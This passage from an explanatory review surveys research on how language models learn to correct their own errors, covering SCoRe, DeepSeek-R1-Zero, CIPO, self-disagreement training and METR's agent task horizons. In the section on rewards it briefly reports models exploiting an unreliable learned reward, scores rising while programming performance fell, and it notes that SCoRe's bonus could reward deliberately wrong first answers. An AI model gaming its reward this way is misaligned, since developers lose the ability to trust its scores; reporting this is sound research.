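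The other failure was collapse, in which the model learns not to change its answer. Many of the fine-tuned models' second attempts were identical to the first. After examples of unchanged right answers were added to the training data, the STaR model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones, but it also corrected fewer wrong answers. With the same addition, the Pair-SFT model did neither on any problem.

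Ordinary reinforcement learning also failed to teach the model to correct itself. When the researchers rewarded only the second attempt, accuracy rose on both attempts but the difference between them did not, and the model soon stopped changing its answers. On the training problems, a model can earn an equally high reward by learning to correct itself or by getting the first answer right and repeating it, and the second strategy is easier to learn.

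### Two stages and a bonus

SCoRe discourages the model from repeating its first answer. In the first stage of training, the model receives a reward only for its second attempt, and a penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model. The first attempts therefore still contain the original model's mistakes, and the model can increase its reward mainly by correcting them.

In the second stage, each attempt gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second attempt also gets a bonus of α × (*r*<sub>2</sub> − *r*<sub>1</sub>), where *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> are these rewards for the first and second attempts and α is a constant, ideally above 1. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, set α to 10 when they rebuilt the method. At that value, the second attempt gets 11 in total for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping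 a right one, 0 for staying wrong and −10 for replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

A bonus like this could train a model to give wrong first answers. This does not seem to have been a serious problem for Gemini, whose first-attempt accuracy on MATH rose from 52.6% to 60.0%. In the rebuilt version, Gemma-2 9B's first answers scored about four points lower on average than those of the other reinforcement learning methods in the comparison. The results varied a lot between training runs, so the cause could be unstable training rather than the bonus.

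Kumar and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the first stage, the gain on the second attempt fell from 4.4 points to 2.2, and without the bonus it fell to 2.6. Each difference is only about ten problems, so some of it may be luck. A version trained on single attempts had the best first answers, at 61.8%, but revising them lowered accuracy by 2.4 points.

Huang and colleagues had objected that the computation used to review answers would be better used for a majority vote. After SCoRe training, combining the two worked best. With a total of 32 solutions generated per problem in each case, a vote among separate solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while a vote among answers the model had revised once raised it by 10.5 points.

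SCoRe trains a model to revise its answer once, when prompted. It does not show that a model will stop partway through an answer and fix a mistake without a prompt.

### Rewarding only the final answer

That behaviour appeared in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1*. The company DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with no supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek gave the model a short prompt to write out its reasoning and then its answer. Programs checked the result and gave one reward for a right answer and another for following the format. The model received no reward for checking its work or backtracking.

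For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The training algorithm, GRPO, compared each answer's reward with the group average, then made the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. If two of the 16 are right, and one of those contains a false start that the model retracted, training makes that whole answer more likely, including the retraction. If all 16 are wrong, the comparison gives no information about how to get the question right.

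Under this scheme, an error that the model repairs uses extra tokens but does not lower its reward. Training therefore reinforces any habit of catching errors before the final answer, without anyone having to identify the errors or show how to fix them.

Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each and produced about 5.3 million answers. The model's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew steadily longer. An intermediate version interrupted its work on an equation with the words "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the beginning. The printed extract doesn't show whether it had made a mistake.

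Guo and colleagues counted words that often accompany reflection, such as "wait", "mistake", "however" and "check". By the end of training, the model used them five to seven times as often as at the start. This count is a rough measure of backtracking, because the list includes words as common as "but" and longer answers contain more of every word.

The word "wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. The researchers call this an "aha moment". However, at step 8,200 they raised the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both answer length and accuracy jumped at that point. The higher limit may partly explain the sudden rise in "wait".

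Once a model has acquired such habits, other models can learn them by imitation. The researchers fine-tuned smaller models on 800,000 examples generated with DeepSeek-R1, a successor to R1-Zero. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME after this training, compared with 47.0% when they applied reinforcement learning directly to a Qwen model of the same size. Demonstrations can therefore be very effective when they come from a model that checks and revises its work in writing, but Guo and colleagues note that human-written answers often omit the steps of reflection and verification.

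### Creating recovery or amplifying it

R1-Zero's developers describe its self-correction habits as emerging from reinforcement learning. Others think the model had already learned these habits in pretraining and reinforcement learning only made them common. If so, large-scale data does teach a form of recovery, but models use it too rarely for it to help much before reinforcement learning.

The best controlled evidence comes from Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They took two pretrained models, one Qwen and one Llama, each with about 3 billion parameters, and gave them identical reinforcement learning on the number game Countdown. Both started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

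Before reinforcement learning, Qwen checked its results and backtracked far more often than Llama. To test whether this explained the gap, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then repeated the reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning on solutions that contained backtracking, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. It stayed at about 30% to 35% after fine-tuning on solutions of the same length filled with placeholder tokens, so the extra length alone did not help.

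Examples that ended in a wrong answer worked just as well as correct ones, as long as they contained the same habits. Llama evidently learned from these examples to try something, check it and go back, rather than how to solve the puzzles. Reinforcement learning then taught it to do this productively. In models that had seen several habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened setting subgoals and working backwards from the target.

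Gandhi and colleagues also looked for these habits in pretraining data. They used a language model to classify 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text and found that backtracking and verification were infrequent even there. This supports the conjecture by Ye, Xu and colleagues that writers leave most of their corrections out of the final text.

The researchers then selected documents that contained the habits and a control set with almost none, and had a larger Qwen model rewrite both sets as questions, thoughts and answers. They trained Llama further on one of the two rewritten sets, each 8.3 million tokens long. After reinforcement learning, the version trained on the set with the habits performed about as well as Qwen, while the control version improved little.

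The most useful result for the question of scale is that a small enriched set changed what Llama could learn, because backtracking was concentrated in it. DeepSeek-V3-Base trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than a million times as many as the enriched set contained. A larger model was not a substitute for the enriched set, since a Llama model with 70 billion parameters still backtracked little before reinforcement learning.

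Gandhi and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviour that already appears in successful attempts. If a model backtracks in 1% of its answers, a group of 16 answers includes at least one example about 15% of the time. At 0.01%, that falls to 0.16%, and training can strengthen the backtracking only if the answer is also correct. The Minecraft agent that never learned to smelt iron had the same problem. Countdown is a favourable case, however, because playing it involves trying options and abandoning them. Noticing an unexpected slip in a calculation may be harder to teach through reinforcement learning.

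### What the base models could already do

R1-Zero's training is consistent with amplification. The number of reflective words rose five- to sevenfold during training, so some must have been present at the start. Guo and colleagues used only web pages and e-books for pretraining, but found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They also say that the base model had seen a significant volume of reasoning traces, which let it produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the reflection in the pretraining data may therefore have come from other models.

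Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for this reading in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, reporting that DeepSeek-V3-Base already produced "aha moments" before any reinforcement learning. They also found that GRPO is biased towards longer answers, especially wrong ones, so growing length alone does not show better reasoning. The tests of OLMo-2 checkpoints also indicate that pretraining can produce some reflection on its own.

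Another challenge came from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper counted a question as solved if any of a model's attempts was right. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On this evidence, the training mostly made a model more likely to give answers it could already reach.

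Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026) offer a partial answer in *Learning from Failures*. Their method, CIPO, supplements ordinary reinforcement learning with practice at correcting failed attempts. They applied it to Qwen3-4B and gave each version of the model 32 attempts at every question from three maths competitions. On average, the original model solved 70.3% of the questions at least once. Ordinary GRPO raised this to between 71.9% and 79.4%, depending on the settings, and CIPO raised it to 85.6%.

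These results suggest that practicing correction can help a model solve problems it otherwise could not, but they do not settle the dispute. Thirty-two attempts are few for this kind of test. Qwen3-4B was also not a base model, since its developers had already trained it further. On the 2024 AIME, CIPO beat the best GRPO version by only three questions out of 30.

The two sides also partly measure different things. Suppose a base model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem and reinforcement learning raises this to 50%. Given 1,000 attempts, the base model will succeed at least once about 63% of the time, so it is fair to say it already had the ability. But an agent partway through a long task usually gets one chance to recover from each mistake, and a recovery that happens once in a thousand tries is then hardly different from none. The evidence at present favors the view that reinforcement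 learning amplifies abilities the base model already has, and that amplification may be what a model needs to use the recoveries in its training data.

### Self-correction in Korean

If reinforcement learning amplifies abilities a model already has, it should fail where those abilities are weak. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, tested this with Korean. Two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, corrected 68% and 73% of flawed maths solutions in English, but only 35% and 39% in Korean.

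The researchers trained three models in Korean with GRPO, rewarding right answers and the required format. They then took 100 problems that a model had originally got wrong from each of two benchmarks, and showed the trained model those wrong solutions. The table gives the share that it corrected. For the columns marked "after tuning", they had first fine-tuned a small group of neurons that matter for processing Korean.

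| Model | School maths, reinforcement learning alone | School maths, after tuning | MATH, reinforcement learning alone | MATH, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 60% | 6% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7% | 53% | 10% | 70% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2% | 4% | 29% | 68% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the tuning aligned Korean questions with reasoning abilities the models already had in English. This is plausible because they adjusted only about 100 neurons. But the tuning data were up to 1,000 solutions, written by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, that contained self-corrections and moved from English to Korean. So the models had seen examples of self-correction, as Llama had in the Countdown experiment. The study shows that reinforcement learning alone was not enough, but not which part of the preparation made the difference.

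Qwen3 corrected oddly few of its mistakes on school maths problems. The researchers suggest that it solves most such problems without needing to correct anything, but this cannot explain the result because the test used problems it had failed.

These correction rates cover only selected failures, and accuracy on the whole benchmark rose much less. Llama's accuracy on MATH rose 2.7 points after tuning with reinforcement learning, compared with 0.2 points after tuning without it.

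### Knowing when to change an answer

SCoRe's largest effect was to stop Gemini from abandoning right answers after a vague hint. Abbasloo and Cheng tested whether this effect persists when an argument replaces the hint. They trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B with SCoRe and several other reinforcement learning methods, all on the same data. Each model answered a question, read an argument against its answer, and answered again.

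After SCoRe training, Qwen's accuracy after the challenge rose from 50.0% to 53.2% across nine benchmarks, and Gemma's rose from 19.9% to 31.5%. However, each model faced arguments it had written itself, and its first answers had also improved, both of which could have affected these results. The researchers therefore repeated the test with the same first answers and opposing arguments for every version of a model.

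SCoRe's advantage then largely disappeared. When Gemini-3.8-flash wrote the arguments, the SCoRe version of Qwen ended with the right answer 51.6% of the time and the untrained version 52.3%. When the first answer was right and the argument wrong, the SCoRe version kept its answer only 27% of the time.

This test was harder than the one SCoRe trains for, in which the model makes its second attempt after an instruction, without facing an opposing argument. The skill transferred poorly to a new kind of challenge, but this does not overturn the original finding.

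The researchers' own method, self-disagreement, trains the model on such arguments directly. The model answers, argues against its answer in a separate context, judges whether the opposing answer is right, and answers again. It earns rewards for a correct first answer, a correct judgment and a correct final answer. It loses reward if it gives up a correct answer or keeps a wrong one after a valid challenge.

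In the same fixed test, the version of Qwen trained this way was right 66.4% of the time. It kept right answers against wrong arguments in 78% of cases, up from 31% before training. It also became harder to correct, accepting right arguments against its wrong answers in 73% of cases, down from 97%. The first change outweighed the second, so the model became better at judging arguments overall.

### The model's own errors and the reward

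In reinforcement learning on mistakes, the model practises on errors it is currently making and is scored on whether its repairs work. Several of these experiments vary either the practice or the scoring while keeping the other, and the results suggest that language models benefit most from having both.

Ren and colleagues varied the age of the errors. At each training step, CIPO gives the model new questions and also has it retry questions it has already attempted, showing it one of its recent attempts at each. After this training, Qwen3-4B averaged 64.4% on six maths benchmarks. It averaged only 60.5% when the attempts all came from the start of training, although it still earned rewards for correcting them. Ordinary GRPO gave 59.8%, or 61.1% with twice as many answers per question, so practice on old errors was no better than extra ordinary training.

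However, training on the model's current errors was not enough without the right reward. CIPO also shows the model some of its correct attempts and penalises it for turning them into wrong ones. Without this penalty, the average fell to 57.4%, below that of ordinary GRPO. As with SCoRe, much of the benefit depended on teaching the model when not to correct an answer.

CIPO also made models better at correcting errors made by people and other models. On a benchmark of flawed maths solutions, the share that Qwen3-4B corrected rose from 67.6% to 75.4% with CIPO and to 70.7% with GRPO. It did not improve on commonsense questions, which were not part of the training. An 8-billion-parameter coding model trained the same way repaired 65.0% of faulty programs, up from 60.8%.

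Abbasloo and Cheng tested a version of their method in which the model went through the whole exchange of arguments but earned a reward only for its first answer. It gave up right answers on 14.0% of all questions, compared with 10.3% for the untrained model and 1.0% for the model trained with the full method. Going through the exchange repeatedly, without a reward for how it responded to the arguments, did not teach the model to keep its right answers.

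Which model wrote the opposing arguments mattered much less. The average gain on the nine benchmarks was 5.9 points when the model wrote its own and 5.1 points when a larger Qwen model wrote them, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. In both cases, the arguments were against the model's own answers.

Imitation methods can also use a form of reward. STaR discards every correction that ends in a wrong answer, but it only trains the model to imitate the successful ones and never makes a failed correction less likely. When Kumar and colleagues used STaR in place of reinforcement learning for SCoRe's second stage, the gain from the second attempt halved to 2.2 points, and final accuracy fell from 64.4% to 58.4%.

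The RaC robots, by contrast, learned to recover from their own errors without any reward, because people showed them what to do each time. A reward can replace these experts, but it only scores the actions the model tries, so the model has to find some recoveries by trial and error. Dreamer 4 similarly improved on its behavior-cloned policy using predicted rewards, with no expert to correct it.

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the result, as in mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues warn that reliable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing, and that models learn to exploit unreliable ones. They saw this when they used a second model to score answers for helpfulness. As training went on, the scores kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

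## Recovery observed in reasoning traces and long tasks

Training experiments show that reinforcement learning can improve self-correction. To see whether models use that ability in ordinary work, researchers read the reasoning that trained models write and follow agents through long tasks. Most visible re-checking in these studies leaves the answer unchanged, and a small agent left about four in five of its errors unrepaired. Yet the best agents now complete software tasks that take a person about a week, which requires making very few serious mistakes, repairing them well, or both.

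### What a re-check changes

For *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions to maths problems from each of eight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Four of the models, including a later version of DeepSeek-R1, were trained with reinforcement learning, and the other four were trained to imitate stronger models. The problems came from five benchmarks, ranging from fairly easy ones to the AIME.

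A separate language model marked each point in the reasoning where a solution reached a possible final answer, and each answer was compared with the one before it. Over 90% of re-checks ended with the same answer, right or wrong, and in most cases fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

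The 2% figure looks worse than it is because a solution usually contains several re-checks. In a sample of 100 solutions, the marking model found 426 answers, or about three re-checks per solution after the first answer. If 1% of re-checks correct an answer, about three solutions in 100 benefit. Many first answers are also already right, so the gain is larger as a share of the wrong ones. If a model's first answers are right 70% of the time, a gain of 3 points corrects a net one in ten of its wrong answers.

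The count also leaves out errors that a model corrects before it reaches any answer, which is the kind of recovery that matters most in long tasks. If a model adds two numbers wrongly, notices, and redoes the sum before answering, Kang and colleagues' method treats all of this as ordinary reasoning. Their results therefore concern how models re-check finished answers and provide little evidence about backtracking halfway through.

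Even so, they show why a "wait" in the text is weak evidence of repair. The word may introduce a correction, a second look at a right answer, or a switch from an approach the model was only trying out. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer strengthens everything in a successful solution, including needless doubts. The models also re-checked more on easy problems than on hard ones, even though they made more mistakes on the hard ones. To count a repair, a researcher has to show that an error was present before the "wait" and gone afterwards.

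Training on reflective data can improve a model's answers without making it much better at correcting its errors. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two ordinary models on solutions that stopped after the first answer, and on others that continued to the sixth, with 28 million tokens in each set. Models trained on the longer solutions scored 4.05 points higher, with 3.75 points coming from better first answers and 0.3 from re-checking. The selected solutions had each reached the right answer more than six times, so most of the re-checks in them probably confirmed an answer that was already right. The comparison therefore mainly tests the effect of training on extra confirmation.

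The researchers also tried stopping the reasoning once a few plausible answers had appeared. This cut token use by 24.5% but lowered accuracy by up to 2.9 points, which is about as large as the whole benefit of re-checking. Outside maths, *Illusions of reflection* (2025) examined whether models repeat the same kind of failure on a second attempt, and reports systematic failures on an open-ended task.

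### Errors in the model's own record

The running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues is one of the few direct tests of whether larger models cope better with their own errors. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but by turn 15 even Qwen3 32B, the best of the ordinary models in that part of the study, had made at least one mistake in more than half its runs.

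Models might get worse over many turns because the input grows longer or because it fills with their own mistakes. One study separated these causes by comparing histories with planted errors to an error-free history of the same length.

Increasing model size solved the problem of length but not the problem of errors. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3) were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was clean. Their accuracy still fell steadily as the history contained more errors, and the researchers report that larger models were, if anything, more sensitive to those errors. In terms of the two-state example, larger models went off track less often, but their accuracy suffered at least as much when they did.

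Sinha and colleagues suspect that this sensitivity comes from the same ability that lets a model learn a task from examples in its prompt. A record full of wrong answers acts as a set of examples to follow. Larger models are better at picking up such patterns, so better prediction probably would not remove the effect.

With "thinking" mode on, Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer and kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Neither reasoning nor training seems to have been enough alone, since ordinary models asked to write out their steps still got worse, and so did the same Qwen3 models with thinking off.

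However, this test gives a model credit for correctly updating a wrong total, so accuracy can hold steady without any repair. The result shows that old errors stopped causing new ones, which matters a great deal in a long task, but it doesn't show that the models fixed the old errors.

Other tests in the paper suggest that the models were ignoring their errors more than handling them. The thinking models' reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Hiding all but the most recent turns helped an ordinary model too, though this only works when the task does not depend on the older turns. When the researchers told models to re-check the total at every turn, Gemma 3 improved at first but then ran out of context. The thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

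The researchers also looked for this pattern on three more realistic benchmarks, in failed runs that other researchers had already labelled by cause. They estimate that repeated or snowballing mistakes resemble this effect in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require tools and web searches), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). They caution that judging single steps in such runs is subjective.

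### Does the failure rate stay constant?

Success rates on tasks of different lengths offer indirect evidence about recovery. METR, which evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to agents. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which METR expects the agent to succeed half the time. Agents usually work several times faster than people do.

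The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of these results in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human, so its success rate falls exponentially with task length. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks should succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. Under this model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent at the time, the measured lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25.

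Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps, that failing any one step fails the task, and that agents "are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes". His model is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens, and it also can't distinguish an agent that makes few errors from one that repairs most of them. An agent with a half-life of one hour could be making about 0.7 errors an hour and repairing none, or making seven and repairing nine out of ten.

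Later analysis contradicted the assumption of a constant failure rate. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a model that adds a shape parameter, *k*. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is 0.5<sup>*x*</sup>, where *x* = (*t*/*h*)<sup>*k*</sup>. A *k* of 1 gives Ord's constant rate, and a lower value means the failure rate falls as a task goes on. The fitted *k* was below 1 for every AI model, between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for the people METR had timed. Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026).

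The formula gives these success rates for agents with the same 50% horizon:

| Shape parameter | Task a tenth as long as the horizon | Twice as long | Eight times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant failure rate) | 93% | 25% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 (typical agent, according to Ord) | 84% | 35% | 9% |
| 0.37 (people) | 74% | 41% | 22% |

The last figure agrees with the data in Ord's first essay, where people succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour ones.

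Hamilton suggests that people's curve declines more slowly because they correct their errors better. He also found that better AI models had lower failure rates overall but not a lower shape parameter. He describes this as a link with model size, but his plots use accuracy. If his reading is right, progress up to early 2026 came from making fewer fatal errors at every task length rather than from handling long tasks more as people do.

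METR's data may not show recovery, because it compares short tasks with long ones, not the early and late parts of one run. Mixing tasks of different difficulty can make the failure rate appear to fall. An agent that never recovers from errors, but has a half-life of 15 minutes on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the other half, would succeed on about 51% of one-hour tasks and 46% of two-hour tasks. A constant failure rate would predict 26% for the two-hour tasks. Real tasks do differ in this way. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Ord had raised a similar objection to the human curve, which pools people of different ability.

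The shape of the curve is also uncertain. Hamilton's model fitted better than METR's own for seven language models and worse for seven others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, a pattern that no fixed failure rate per minute can fit. A commenter in the online discussion *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* disputes the gap between AI and people, arguing from METR's fits that Claude's success now declines with task length about as slowly as people's does.

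### Errors and repairs in annotated runs

*ReflectPO* (2026) measured recovery more directly by examining Qwen3-8B's runs step by step on two benchmarks in which an agent uses software tools over many turns. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, marked every clear error and judged whether the agent later recovered from it. Errors appeared in 79% of runs on one benchmark and 96% on the other. The agent recovered from 18.7% of its wrong steps, and it corrected every error in 14.2% of the runs that had any.

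Qwen3-8B is a small 2025 model that learned to reason mainly by imitating stronger models, so its results are weak evidence about what reinforcement learning can do. They also do not apply to the leading agents of late 2026.

A study of successful runs gives a more favourable impression. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) examined agents that type commands into a computer. The researchers sorted successes on 36 tasks by whether the agent anticipated a problem or hit an error, diagnosed it and repaired it. Repairs accounted for 39% to 44% of successes across four versions of the agent.

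Both results could hold for the same agent, because a low recovery rate can still account for a large share of its successes. If 20 of 100 runs succeed without errors and the agent fully recovers from errors in 14% of the other 80, it gains about 11 more successes. Recovery is then involved in 11 of 31 successes, or about 35%.

An unrepaired error does not always ruin a run, however. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people examined each of 50 failed runs and counted a step as wrong only if all three agreed. Besides the critical error in each run, they found 331 others, an average of about 6.6 per run. They sorted these into errors the agent repaired, errors that persisted, and errors that remained but did no harm. Counting only repairs therefore understates how well an agent copes with its errors.

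Step-by-step labels are also somewhat uncertain, since annotators' agreement on which steps were wrong was 0.54, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People agree more about whether a whole run succeeded. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), that agreement ranged from 0.77 to 0.88 for three agents that operate a computer through its screen: Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, EvoCUA-32B and OpenCUA-72B.

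The same study separates noticing an error from repairing it. Annotators mark the step that caused a failure and the step at which the agent first acknowledges that something has gone wrong. The gap between them is the delay in noticing, and some agents never notice before the run ends. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) suggests that pointing out the error helps agents, as it helped the models that Tyen and colleagues tested. Its evidence comes from 2,518 runs, most of them on software and command-line tasks that took about 30 steps on average.

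### How long the tasks are now

METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

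Assuming a 40-hour working week and a roughly constant failure rate, an agent with a 50% horizon of one working week makes a fatal error about once every 58 hours of human work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in early 2025, made one about every hour and a half. Agents have therefore become about 40 times better at avoiding fatal errors or repairing errors before they become fatal. We cannot tell from the horizon how much each contributed.

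The exact lengths are uncertain. METR's previous task set, released in January 2026, had 31 tasks that took eight hours or longer, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. In March, METR noted that its results were becoming more sensitive to the method of analysis as agents solved more of the tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculated that plausible errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would change the doubling time by less than 10%.

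Horizons are much shorter in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

Recovery may be part of the reason agents do better on tasks whose results a program can check. An agent can see from a failed test or an error message that something is wrong, so repairing a program is often easier than intrinsic self-correction. A poorly chosen research question produces no error message. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models in METR's update also had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. But developers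 can also apply reinforcement learning more easily to checkable tasks, so agents may do better on them because they practised on them, because they get feedback while working, or because the tasks need less judgement.

### What changed between models

Researchers cannot tell how a model learned to recover from errors just by observing the finished model. Developers of the leading models do not disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot count the corrections in it or tell how many were written by other models. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-6 Astra, developers also changed the size of the models, the data, the amount of reinforcement learning and the software that lets agents use tools. Any of these changes could explain a longer task horizon.

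DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are easier to compare because both were built from the same pretrained model. Sinha and colleagues asked them to add up a list of dictionary entries in a single turn. V3, answering directly, failed with more than about six entries, while R1 managed over 100. But R1 also wrote out its reasoning first, so the comparison combines the effect of its training with the effect of working step by step. Even this imperfect comparison isn't available for commercial models. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 entries with at least 80% accuracy and Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432, but nobody outside the two companies can say how much of that difference comes from the text the models were trained on and how much from training on their own attempts.
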